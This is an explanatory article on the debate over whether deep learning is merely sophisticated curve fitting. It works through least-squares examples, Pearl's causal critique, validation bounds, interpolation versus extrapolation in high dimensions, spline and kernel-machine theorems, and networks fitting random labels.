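# The view that deep learning is only sophisticated curve fitting

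## What the curve-fitting claim says

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind chatbots, image generators, automatic translation and protein-structure prediction. It uses deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through examples. Some computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers hold that a network, however capable, is only a flexible curve drawn through data, like a spreadsheet trend line with far more adjustable numbers. Others think that training can leave a network with something closer to a working model of whatever produced the data.

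Whether a deep learning system does more than fit curves matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on it. *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, opens with the question of whether a chatbot reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning, and links the answer to what people can trust AI to do and how closely they must supervise it. Freeborn warns in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) that a system that predicts accurately only within the narrow range of its training data may fail catastrophically in a new setting.

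### A line fitted to a parabola

Curve fitting means choosing the parameters of a function, its adjustable numbers, so that its outputs match given data as closely as possible. Suppose that two quantities obey the rule y = x², and that an analyst who does not know the rule has exact measurements for every x between 0 and 1. The analyst decides to fit a straight line, y = ax + b. The usual criterion is least squares, which means making the average squared gap between line and data as small as possible:

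L(a, b) = ∫₀¹ (x² − ax − b)² dx

Both derivatives of L are zero at the minimum. That gives two equations, a/2 + b = 1/3 and a/3 + b/2 = 1/4, whose solution is a = 1 and b = −1/6. The best line is therefore y = x − 1/6.

This line does well between 0 and 1, where its error never exceeds 1/6 and reaches that value only at the two ends. At x = 3, the line gives 2.83, while the true value is 9. The line is good for interpolation, which is prediction inside the range of the data, but not for extrapolation, which is prediction outside it.

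If the analyst fits a quadratic, y = ax² + bx + c, to the same data by the same criterion, the best fit is a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, which gives the exact value, 9, at x = 3. The quadratic is as much a fitted curve as the line was, but it extrapolates correctly because the family of functions the analyst chose from happens to contain the true rule.

Measurements up to x = 1 cannot establish that the quadratic holds beyond that point, though. A function that equals x² up to x = 1 and then follows the straight line 2x − 1 fits them equally well, but it gives 5 at x = 3 instead of 9. An analyst who predicts 9 needs some further reason to think that a single rule holds that far out. Real measurements also contain noise, and an error in the fitted coefficient of x² shifts the prediction nine times as much at x = 3 as at x = 1.

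### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers (the weights W), adds further numbers (the biases b) and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function σ. For a network of N layers this gives

f(x) = σ(W_N σ(… σ(W₁x + b₁) …) + b_N)

and the parameters are all the weights and biases together. The most common choice of σ leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The whole function then consists of flat pieces joined along creases. Freeborn trained a small network of this kind, with two inner layers of 24 units each and about 700 parameters, on 262,144 points computed from a formula for a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater. The learned surface resembles the landscape, but flat facets make it up.

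A network is trained in the same way as the line. A loss, such as the average squared error, measures how badly the outputs miss the data, and an algorithm called gradient descent lowers it in small steps. For the line, start at a = 0 and b = 0, where the loss is 0.2. The slope of the loss is −1/2 in the direction of a and −2/3 in the direction of b. Moving each parameter downhill by half its slope gives a = 1/4 and b = 1/3, and the loss drops to about 0.07. Further steps approach a = 1 and b = −1/6, where the loss is 1/180. A network's loss has a far more complicated shape than the bowl in this example, so the steps are not guaranteed to end at the lowest point, and their endpoint can depend on the starting values.

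Practitioners divide their examples into training data, which the algorithm uses to set the parameters, and test data, which it never uses. A good score on the test data shows that the network has done more than memorise. But both sets usually come from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution, so this test is like checking the line at new points between 0 and 1.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. Its input is a passage encoded as numbers, its output is a probability for every possible next piece, and the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next. Developers usually train the network further for other goals, for instance by using human ratings of its answers. Current models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are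 betting billions it isn't enough*.

### Simulations with tuned parameters

Scientists also fit parameters in programs that are not trend lines. A tuned simulation solves equations from theory and has some free parameters that its makers adjust to match observations. Climate models are the standard example. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a core that solves the equations of motion for air and water on a grid, with points typically 25 to 300 kilometres apart. Clouds and turbulence are too small for such a grid, so modellers represent them with approximate submodels. These submodels contain numbers that theory and observation often constrain poorly. Tuning means choosing values for those numbers that bring the output closer to selected observations.

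One such number scales the speed at which ice crystals fall. A higher speed means fewer ice clouds, so the simulated planet absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space. Modellers adjust numbers like this one until incoming and outgoing energy nearly balance. Changing the balance by only one watt per square metre typically moves the simulated global surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. In a 2014 survey by Hourdin and colleagues, 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjust parameters to obtain properties they want.

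Much climate model tuning is done by trial and error, which *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) calls "hand tuning" and tries to replace with systematic methods. In *Climate Model Tuning with Online Synchronization-Based Parameter Estimation* (2025), researchers used gradient descent to tune six parameters of a small atmospheric model. The parameters started between 20% and 80% too low, and the error fell below 20% after 1,500 days of training. The target was an idealised "truth" whose parameters the model could match exactly, which is easier than matching the real atmosphere. Neural networks are trained with the same kind of fitting step.

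### Where the slogan comes from

Suspicion of adjustable parameters is much older than deep learning. In the spring of 1953 the physicist Freeman Dyson took a bus to Chicago to show Enrico Fermi a set of calculations about the strong nuclear force, which agreed rather well with Fermi's measurements. As Dyson (2004) tells it, Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters had gone into them. The answer was four. Fermi then quoted the mathematician John von Neumann: with four parameters he could fit an elephant, and with five he could make it wiggle its trunk. (People have since tried to draw the animal. *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (2024) makes a new attempt after observing that nobody had defined the problem properly.)

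The remark warns against trusting agreement that could come from free parameters alone. Fermi had first complained that the theory had neither a clear physical picture nor a consistent mathematical formalism. He was right about the theory, which lacked quarks, the constituents of protons and mesons that physicists had yet to discover. For a network with billions of parameters, the elephant remark is a good reason to ignore a close match to the training data. It is a weaker objection to success on test data, because the parameters were already fixed when the test began.

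The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the claim its present wording in 2018. He had won the Turing Award for methods that let machines reason with probabilities, and had since turned to the mathematics of cause and effect. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he placed all of deep learning at the level of associations and said that its impressive achievements "amount to just fitting a curve to data". When the interviewer concluded that machine learning did not impress him, Pearl replied that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. He objected that curve fitting leaves things out, above all a model of the environment that a machine could use to plan an experiment or work out what it should have done differently.

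In the same year Adnan Darwiche, another computer scientist, made a related argument using the term "function fitting". He compared deep learning to students fitting a simple function to measurements from a physics or chemistry lab. In one of his examples, blowing air into a balloon raises a lever. A function fitted to measurements of air volume and lever height may predict the height well, but it does not predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon, because it does not capture the mechanism. Darwiche, too, thought the success of fitting remarkable. He took it as a discovery about the tasks, some of which turned out to need no explicit modelling or reasoning.

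Pearl has since revised his view of language models. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that text can contain causal information, so his earlier restriction no longer holds for networks trained on text. He still denied that ChatGPT has its own causal model. Other writers have kept the original claim. Graziani (2026), in *The Coming AI Winter*, asserts that every AI system, including language models, only approximates the distribution behind its data and optimises a rule for making decisions from it. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* calls what the most advanced systems do "an advanced form of curve fitting".

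### Three readings of the claim

People who say that deep learning is curve fitting may mean quite different things. Much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Read mathematically, the claim is that a network is a function whose parameters an algorithm has set by reducing a loss on data. This is true by construction. Freeborn argues that networks often do understand things in a limited sense, but fully accepts that in the literal sense they "really are sophisticated curve fitters".

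On the association reading, a network represents only which things tend to occur together, so it cannot work out what would follow if someone changed something (an intervention) or what would have happened had things been different (a counterfactual). Pearl made this claim in 2018 and supported it with a mathematical argument about what each kind of data can establish.

On the trust reading, the claim means that a network's scores within the range of its data, however good, give no reason to trust it outside that range.

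The mathematical reading does not entail the trust reading, because knowing that a function was fitted to data is not enough to predict how it behaves away from that data. In the parabola example, least squares produced both the line and the quadratic from the same data, but at x = 3 the line is badly wrong and the quadratic is exactly right.

The association reading doesn't follow either. A function fitted to years of barometer readings and storms may forecast storms well, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. If doctors assign doses of a drug at random and a statistician fits a line to the results, the slope estimates the effect of changing the dose. Both cases use the same arithmetic but differ in how the data arose. Pearl allows for something like this. Asked about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, he told Mackenzie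 that it does train machines on interventions, and he put it at "level one and three-fourths" on his three-level scale. He added that such a system can't infer anything about a move it has never tried.

The association and trust readings are also independent. A mere association can hold well beyond its data, as when a barometer still predicts storms in years outside the records, provided nobody tampers with it. Conversely, the line from the drug trial may describe cause and effect correctly and still be wrong at doses higher than any the doctors gave.

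None of this shows that either claim is false of actual networks, and critics have a serious reply. In the parabola example, the fit found the right curve mostly because the analyst chose the quadratic family. Nobody makes so narrow a choice for a large network. Its family of functions is wide enough to include close approximations to the true rule, the false one that bends away at x = 1, and a vast number of others that match the training data about equally well. Calling training "curve fitting" doesn't settle which of these it tends to select.

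### Regression and simulation are different comparisons

Critics who call neural networks curve fitting sometimes compare them to ordinary regression and sometimes to simulations with tuned parameters. These comparisons support different conclusions, but the critics treat them as if they supported the same one.

| | What people fix beforehand | What the data determine | Reason to trust it outside the data |
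|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | A simple form, such as a line | Usually a few coefficients | A belief that the form still holds there |
| Tuned simulation | Equations from theory, plus approximate submodels | Uncertain numbers, mostly in the submodels | The equations, where they and the submodels still hold |
| Neural network | A layered architecture, a loss and a training procedure | Up to hundreds of billions of parameters | In dispute |

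Training a neural network closely resembles regression mathematically. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, a blog essay, concedes that the equations and code are nearly identical to those for fitting a statistical model, but argues that the process has more in common with teaching a student a skill. Its main example is a network trained on images without labels, perhaps by filling in missing parts. A simple linear classifier can then use the network's internal outputs to sort the images, and the same outputs can be used for other tasks. A regression of house prices on floor area yields nothing comparable. This reuse suggests that "regression with more parameters" leaves out something that needs explaining, though it does not show that a network has captured the rules behind its data, and the essay admits that it has no full theory.

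A simulation differs in where its form comes from. Physicists established the equations of motion long before anyone tuned a climate model, and those equations should hold in climates that nobody has observed. Tuning fills in what they leave open. A critic who says that a network is no better than a tuned simulation is therefore rating the network highly, while a defender who welcomes the comparison has to show that the network learned something in training that serves the same purpose as the equations.

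Some programs now combine all of these. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes a climate model in which a learned component replaces the conventional submodel for the physics of cloud droplets and ice. The researchers still had to retune the rest of the model to get a balanced climate, although the learned component left them fewer parameters to tune.

There are three competing views of what fitting can achieve. The deflationary view is that deep learning is only curve fitting, so its success gives no reason to trust it beyond the range of its data. The structural view is that training can make a network represent the rules that produced its data, and its success can then extend as far as those rules hold. The patchwork view, an intermediate position that Freeborn defends under the name "fractured understanding", is that networks learn real regularities,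 but in local fragments that do not join into one general model.

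## What validation supports and what each side predicts

People who hold any of the three views can agree on what a good test score establishes, because that follows from probability theory. They disagree about cases the test did not sample.

### What a held-out test establishes

Validation means checking a model against data not used to build it, to judge whether to trust it for a stated use. In machine learning, this usually means counting the network's mistakes on held-out test data.

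Suppose that a network for sorting photographs makes 300 mistakes on 10,000 held-out photographs, an observed error rate of 3%. The true error rate is the probability of a mistake on a fresh photograph from the same source. It may be higher than 3%, because the 10,000 photographs may happen to be easy ones. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the likely gap. If the n test cases are independent draws from one distribution, then for any margin t

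P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.014. So with 95% confidence, the true error rate lies between 1.6% and 4.4%.

The formula has no term for the number of parameters or for how the network works inside. If a network that represents the rules behind its data and one that has stored a million fragments get the same score, the same guarantee applies to both. This makes the held-out test very useful in practice, but it also means that the score is not evidence for the deflationary view over the structural view, or the reverse.

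The guarantee requires independent test cases and a network that is final before the test begins, conditions that developers often break. Ten thousand frames from ten videos provide far fewer than 10,000 independent cases. If developers prepare 1,000 versions and report whichever scores best on the same test data, the margin has to cover all 1,000 and grows to about 0.023. That figure no longer holds if they use earlier scores to design later versions.

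The most important condition is that the test cases and the later cases come from the same distribution. Suppose 1% of the photographs at the source are night scenes, and the network gets all of them wrong but only 2% of the others. Its true error rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or just under 3%. If a customer installs it in a camera that takes half its pictures at night, the error rate is 51%. The test was still done correctly, and the 3% figure was accurate for photographs from the original source.

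If no type of case is more than B times as common in use as it was at the source of the test data, the error rate in use is at most B times the true error rate at that source. If B is 2, for example, a 3% error rate can rise to at most 6%. In the camera example, B is 50, so the bound is above 100% and useless. No value of B is large enough if use includes a type of case that could not have appeared in the test.

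Testers can extend the guarantee by sampling groups of cases instead of single cases. To estimate how a diagnostic network will do in hospitals that supplied none of its data, for example, they can pick 20 hospitals at random from a national list and measure the error rate at each. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but n is now 20, however many patients each hospital has, and the margin is 0.30. The result covers the average error rate across the hospitals on that list but doesn't cover hospitals in other countries.

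### The same limit in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science had studied this limit before deep learning became successful. They traditionally held that data alone cannot settle what form a fitted curve should take, so simplicity or a background theory has to decide. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that data can help after all. They relied on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike had published in 1973. Akaike's criterion scores a family of curves by

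(log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve) − k

where the log-likelihood measures fit and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Under Akaike's conditions, each parameter makes a family look better on the data in hand than it will on new data, by about one unit on average. Subtracting k corrects for this. A quadratic has one more parameter than a line, so it wins only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one.

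*A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success* (Forster 2006) applies the idea to the planets. Copernicus built each orbit from circles moving on circles. Adding a circle can never make the best fit worse, and with enough circles the model can follow any path arbitrarily closely. Kepler's ellipses have only a few parameters per planet and fit only approximately. Some Copernican model therefore fits more closely than Kepler's, but a penalty for the number of parameters plausibly reverses the ranking.

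Akaike's theorem, however, does not cover models with more parameters than data points, which include many neural networks. Forster prefers leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one data point, fits the model to the others, measures the error on the missing point, and repeats this for every point. Forster proves that in least-squares fitting, the error on a missing point is never smaller than the error at the same point when the fit includes it. Cross-validation thus removes the improvement in fit that comes from including the tested point, without counting parameters, much as a held-out test does.

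Neither method measures how well a model predicts outside the range of the data. Forster defines predictive accuracy by imagining new samples from the same stretch of a planet's path. In an earlier paper, *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science* (2002), he acknowledges that Akaike's explanation covers only "interpolative" accuracy. Given enough data, a model with many circles would predict positions on that stretch better than Kepler's ellipse. Forster concludes that predictive accuracy cannot be the only goal of science.

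He adds another kind of success, in which separate measurements of the same theoretical quantity agree. Under Kepler's third law, the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun, divided by the square of its period, is the same for every planet. In units of the Earth's distance and the Earth's year, this ratio is 1.00 for both Mars and Jupiter, although astronomers measure the two planets separately. A model built from circles would allow any pair of values. Such agreement is a reason to expect the law to hold for an undiscovered planet, and no score on the known planets' positions could provide that reason.

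Scientists can also deliberately test a model under conditions that differ from those used to fit it. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, distinguish cross-validation, which tests a model on a new sample from the same experimental design, from their own method, which uses a new design. For example, a psychologist might fit a model of forgetting to delays of up to ten minutes and then test it at a delay of one day. If the model passes, that supports trusting it for delays of up to a day, though not necessarily for longer ones.

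### The difference-of-degree argument

These results bear on a common argument that compares networks with tuned simulations such as climate models. It runs as follows.

1. A tuned simulation and a neural network are both functions with adjustable parameters.
2. In both cases, people set the parameters by comparing outputs with data.
3. In both cases, people have reason to trust the result because its outputs agree with data.
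4. So the same rules of validation apply to both, and neither deserves trust outside the conditions in which someone has checked it.

Ordinary regressions and deep networks are both functions with adjustable parameters, and philosophers have found further reasons to put them on one scale. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, ranks scientific models by how many of their parts stand for something in the system they describe. Nearly every term in an ordinary regression stands for something. A lattice gas automaton models a fluid as particles hopping between points on a grid. Most of its parts correspond to nothing in a real fluid, but physicists have used such models in place of full fluid simulations because they need less computation. Duede puts deep networks towards this highly idealised end of the scale. Their inputs and outputs stand for measurable things,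 but there is no good evidence that their inner units generally do.

Placing networks and simulations on this scale does not show how reliable either is. The regression ranks above the lattice gas, but its straight line may fail just outside its data, while the lattice gas reproduces large-scale flow patterns.

The claim about setting parameters is true of a simulation's tuned parts and of nearly everything in a network. The claim about trust is the weak step, because a simulation's equations also have support beyond the data used to tune and test it, as the laws of motion in a climate model do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* attributes a similar point to the economist John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1921. When someone proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data that confirm it, some other support, usually theoretical, typically prompted the proposal.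 A hypothesis made only to fit the data lacks that support.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a simulation's tuned parts have no such support either. Suppose a programmer simulates a ball falling through air. Newton's second law gives the acceleration, but the programmer has no theory of air resistance and guesses that it is proportional to speed. The programmer then tunes the constant until the simulated ball's speed levels off at 10 metres per second, as the real ball's does. In fact, the resistance on an ordinary ball grows roughly with the square of its speed. A ball stops accelerating when the resistance equals its weight, so for a ball of the same size that weighs four times as much, the simulation predicts a final speed of 40 metres per second, while the real final speed is 20.

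The reply is correct about air resistance, but it does not apply to the whole simulation. In the first moments of the fall there is hardly any resistance, so Newton's law determines almost everything and the simulation is right for both balls. How much to trust an output therefore depends on which parts of the program it relies on.

Forster's standard of agreeing measurements can also show which tuned parts to distrust. If the programmer tunes the resistance constant separately for each ball, the heavy ball needs twice the value that the light one does, which suggests that the assumed formula for resistance is wrong. If resistance is instead made proportional to the square of the speed, both balls give the same constant.

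So the conclusion of the difference-of-degree argument is half right. The same rule does cover simulations and networks, and under it each part deserves trust as far as the evidence supports it. But either may still deserve trust in unchecked conditions, because the evidence for a part may come from outside the test.

A network starts at a disadvantage here, even if it has learned the right rules in training. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, points out that researchers have built good weather-predicting networks using almost no scientific knowledge about weather. He argues that a network could in principle contain an explanation of what it predicts, but that the scientists using it typically do not know whether it does. Someone who knows that a program contains Newton's law can rely on three centuries of evidence for that law, but the user of a network can do so only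 after finding out that the network has learned the law and relies on it. The gap between networks and simulations is therefore in what people know about them, and research on networks could narrow it.

### What counts as inside the data

On the deflationary view, a network should be trusted only within the range of its training data. For a single number, that range runs from the smallest value to the largest. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of 3,072 numbers, and it is much less clear which images fall within the range of thousands of such photographs.

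In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a new case as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training points, and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. They found that interpolation in this sense almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions.

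A point inside the hull must lie within the observed range of every coordinate. With 1,000 training points, a new point from the same distribution has a 999/1,001 chance of falling within the observed range of any one coordinate. With 3,000 independent coordinates, the chance of falling within all the ranges is (999/1,001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%. The hull is far smaller than the box these ranges define, so the chance of landing inside it is even lower.

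Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points tends to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and to 0 if there are fewer. At d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion.

Real images are not evenly spread, so Balestriero and colleagues tested three standard collections. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they used more pixels. They then tested the internal outputs of a trained network, which turns each image into 512 numbers. When they used ten of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% to 95% of test images lay inside the hull. With 30 numbers, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for the two collections of photographs. Networks correctly classify many images outside the hull, so being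 outside it is a poor sign that a network will fail. Balestriero and colleagues call for better definitions of interpolation and extrapolation.

How far a case lies from the training hull may matter more than whether it lies inside or outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a case just outside the hull but close to known examples may be easier than one in an empty region within it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the test images in CIFAR-10 lie outside the hull, but only by about 27% of its diameter. But according to *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021), a test image has to change considerably to reach the hull, and the changes affect the objects in the picture.

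The AI researcher François Chollet measures the range differently. As Freeborn presents his position, natural data such as photographs lie on a thin curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and gradual changes of lighting, angle or shape connect the few that look like scenes. Training flattens this surface, so the network can predict a new case from its neighbours on the surface. Chollet counts this as interpolation even when the case lies outside the convex hull.

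Points on a circle illustrate the difference. Suppose the training data are points at every tenth degree, and the new case is at 15 degrees. It lies outside the hull because straight lines between points on a circle pass inside the circle. Every new point on the circle is therefore an extrapolation by that definition, however many training points there are. Yet the new case is halfway between two neighbours when measured by angle. The centre of the circle, by contrast, lies well inside the hull but resembles none of the data.

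Balestriero and colleagues also tested data lying on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. The number of points needed to keep new cases inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. This result is correct but doesn't refute Chollet, who would measure distance along the curve. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right about most predictions and that networks probably do badly on inputs outside the manifold.

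Chollet's measure fits the intuition behind the deflationary view better. Its weakness is that nobody can specify the manifold of all photographs, so researchers have to estimate it, often with a neural network.

### Choosing the measure before the test

An experiment by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, shows that this choice can determine whether a failure counts as interpolation or extrapolation. As Freeborn recounts it, Marcus trained a small network to output the same number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on nearby even numbers and gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the network failed at interpolation. But if the inputs are binary digits, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number ends in 1. The last digit never varied in training, so 7 lies outside the hull and the network failed at extrapolation. Marcus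 took the result as a failure outside the training set, though someone who had committed to the number line would have had to count it as a failure inside.

The deflationary view is testable only if its supporters say beforehand how they will measure a case's distance from the training data and how far counts as outside it. Otherwise, if a network succeeds on a strange case, they can say that the case must have been close to something in the training data, and if it fails, they can say that the case was too far away.

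Critics also have to turn a claim about trust into a prediction. If success inside the range of the data gives no reason to expect success outside it, then good scores inside should not predict scores outside, and errors should generally grow with distance even where the rule behind the data still holds. An occasional lucky success would be consistent with the claim, but repeated success on cases that critics had agreed in advance to call distant would count heavily against it.

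Each of the measures already described has a problem here. If critics use the convex hull, their prediction is already false, because ordinary test images lie outside the hull and networks do well on them. If they use the manifold as the network itself has learned it, the test may be circular, because a network may succeed on exactly the cases that its own internal outputs place near familiar ones. The measure therefore needs to be independent of the network being tested.

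Experimenters can avoid much of this by choosing what to leave out of the training data. They might train a network to add numbers of up to five digits and test it on eight-digit numbers, which are longer than any it was trained on. Or they might train it on red squares, red circles and blue circles and test it on blue squares, which combine familiar parts in a new way. Critics need to say in advance whether a new combination counts as inside the data, since much of what a language model writes could be described as a new combination of familiar parts. It is also hard to know what a language model's training text left out.

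Supporters of the structural view must also name the rule they think a network has learned and say where it holds. Otherwise, they could explain every failure by saying that some other rule applied. The patchwork view is the hardest to refute, because it allows for both success and failure. It makes a prediction only if its supporters can say where the fragments end, perhaps based on how often each type of case appears in the training data.

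In the table below, an altered task keeps the rule of a familiar task but changes its form. A probe is a small model trained to recover a given quantity from a network's internal activity. The predictions about internal states cover both what a probe can recover and whether the network uses it. A deflationist can accept that a probe succeeds, since a network may contain traces of a quantity it does not use.

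| | Deflationary view | Structural view | Patchwork view |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Errors grow with distance from the training data, even where the rule still holds | Errors stay low wherever the rule holds, whatever the distance | Success and failure occur at the same distance, depending on which fragment applies |
| Interventions | Correct only for changes whose results are already in the data | Correct for untried changes too, if the network has learned the causal rules | Correct for familiar types of change, unreliable when several interact |
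| Altered tasks | Accuracy falls sharply when the form becomes unfamiliar | Accuracy holds as long as the rule stays the same | Accuracy survives some alterations and collapses under others that look just as small |
| Internal states | Useful correlations, but no organised record of the states and rules behind the data | Probes recover those states, and altering them changes the outputs as the rules require | Several partial records, each used in some contexts, which may conflict |
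| Unprecedented physical events | Forecasts fail once an event goes beyond the records | Forecasts remain good if the same physical laws govern the event | Forecasts are good where the event resembles known local patterns and poor elsewhere |

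## Theorems on networks as fitted functions

A network small enough to work out by hand shows the exact sense in which deep learning is curve fitting. Write r(u) for the usual nonlinear function, which turns negative numbers into zero. A unit that applies it is a rectified linear unit. Here is a network with one input and three such units:

f(x) = ⅓ r(x) + ⅔ r(x − ⅓) + ⅔ r(x − ⅔)

Below x = 0, all three units output zero. Between 0 and ⅓, only the first is active, so the graph has slope ⅓. The second unit switches on at ⅓ and raises the slope to 1, and the third switches on at ⅔ and raises it to 5/3. The graph consists of four straight pieces joined at three creases. It meets the parabola y = x² at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and stays within 1/36 of it between those points.

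The graph has no more creases past x = 1, so it continues in a straight line and reaches 4.33 at x = 3, where the parabola reaches 9. With n evenly spaced units, the largest error between 0 and 1 shrinks to 1/(4n²), but the value at x = 3 is 5 − 2/n, which stays below 5 however many units there are. As n grows, the network approaches the false rule that gives 5 at x = 3 in the parabola example.

### Splines and universal approximation

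Mathematicians call a function made of joined pieces a spline. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) proved that a large class of deep networks, including the standard designs for images, are compositions of splines built by taking the largest of several linear functions. The simplest example is r(u), the larger of 0 and u. For any single input x, the whole network therefore reduces to a linear formula, Ax + b, where A and b may differ between inputs. Splines can only approximate networks with smoothly curved units.

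A statistician who fits a spline by hand usually has to decide where the pieces join, which is hard in many dimensions. In a network's spline, the weights determine both the slopes and the joins, so training moves the joins too. Stacking layers also multiplies the number of pieces. The two-unit network g(x) = 2r(x) − 4r(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If its output passes through a second copy of g, the graph has two peaks. Ten copies in a row give 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces, using 20 units. A single-layer network would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same graph.

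The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others first proved in 1989, states that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some network with a single inner layer can represent the function to within that tolerance everywhere in the region. The construction above needs 50 units to stay within 0.0001 of the parabola between 0 and 1.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, though people sometimes cite it as proof that networks can learn anything. Training may not find those weights, and the guarantee does not apply outside the region. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval, but that is not a reason to trust a fitted polynomial outside the range of its data.

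### Prediction by similarity to examples

A more recent theorem seems to support the deflationary view directly. It relates networks to kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new case with stored training examples:

y(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and the numbers aᵢ are the weights given to each example. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that gradient descent produces a model of approximately this form, whatever the architecture.

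The proof follows the effect of each training step. To reduce the error on example xᵢ, gradient descent shifts the parameters in proportion to ∇y(xᵢ), the list of rates at which the output at xᵢ responds to each parameter. The same shift changes the output at any other input x, in proportion to the dot product ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ). If the two outputs depend on the parameters in similar ways, correcting one moves the other. Adding up all the steps gives

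y(x) = b(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ) dt

where b(x) is the output of the untrained network and L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss at example i. Domingos calls the accumulated dot product the path kernel. The formula is exact for infinitely small steps. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, extended it to steps of ordinary size, with a leftover error that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes.

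Domingos concludes from the theorem that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples, and he doubts the common belief that deep learning discovers new representations of its data. He also thinks the theorem helps explain why accuracy can fall quickly as an input moves away from the nearest training example.

The theorem proves less than that, because training also produces the similarity measure. In an ordinary kernel machine, the user typically chooses K beforehand, whereas the path kernel depends on the route the parameters took during training, and so on the data. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network to separate points on two sides of a line, then found the training points most similar to a given point under the network's kernel. Training had distorted the plane so that most of these neighbours had the same label. The kernel contained what the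 network had learned about the task, so calling the network a kernel machine doesn't explain what it learned. Kernel machines that relearn their own similarity measure can even show grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after they fit the training data. As Domingos notes, the path kernel machine's coefficients also depend on the new input x, unlike those in an ordinary kernel machine.

Similarity in this sense does not have to decrease with distance either. Suppose the model is y = wx², w starts at 0, and the only training example is y = 1 at x = 1. The derivative of the output with respect to w is x², so the dot product between x = 3 and the example is 9 × 1 = 9, nine times the example's similarity to itself. Training raises w to 1, and the model then predicts 9 at x = 3, which is correct for y = x². Domingos's own example is a sine wave, whose peaks can be arbitrarily far apart and still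 be close in this measure.

The theorem also covers models that critics prefer to neural networks. Domingos points out that it applies to Bayesian networks trained by gradient descent, and Pearl is the best-known developer of Bayesian networks. It would also apply to a simulation of a falling ball if a programmer tuned the air-resistance constant by gradient descent. That simulation can contain Newton's law and still be a kernel machine in Domingos's sense, so the fact that a model is a kernel machine is no reason to distrust it outside its training data.

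### Fitting random labels

Statisticians used to explain good test scores by the limited size of the family of functions being fitted. If a family is too small to fit random data, a close fit to real data probably reflects a real regularity. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether this explanation works for networks. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, with one picked at random from the ten categories, so that there was no regularity to learn.

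A network called Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, matched every training label even when the labels were random. It then scored 9.8% on test photographs, about what guessing would give. When trained the same way on the true labels, it also matched all of them and scored 86% on the test photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network matched 95% of about a million random training labels from 1,000 categories.

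Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one inner layer and 2n + d parameters can produce any set of labels for n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction resembles the three-unit network above. It places the inputs along a line, puts a crease between each neighbouring pair, and sets the slopes one at a time to match each label. For the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, 103,072 parameters are enough.

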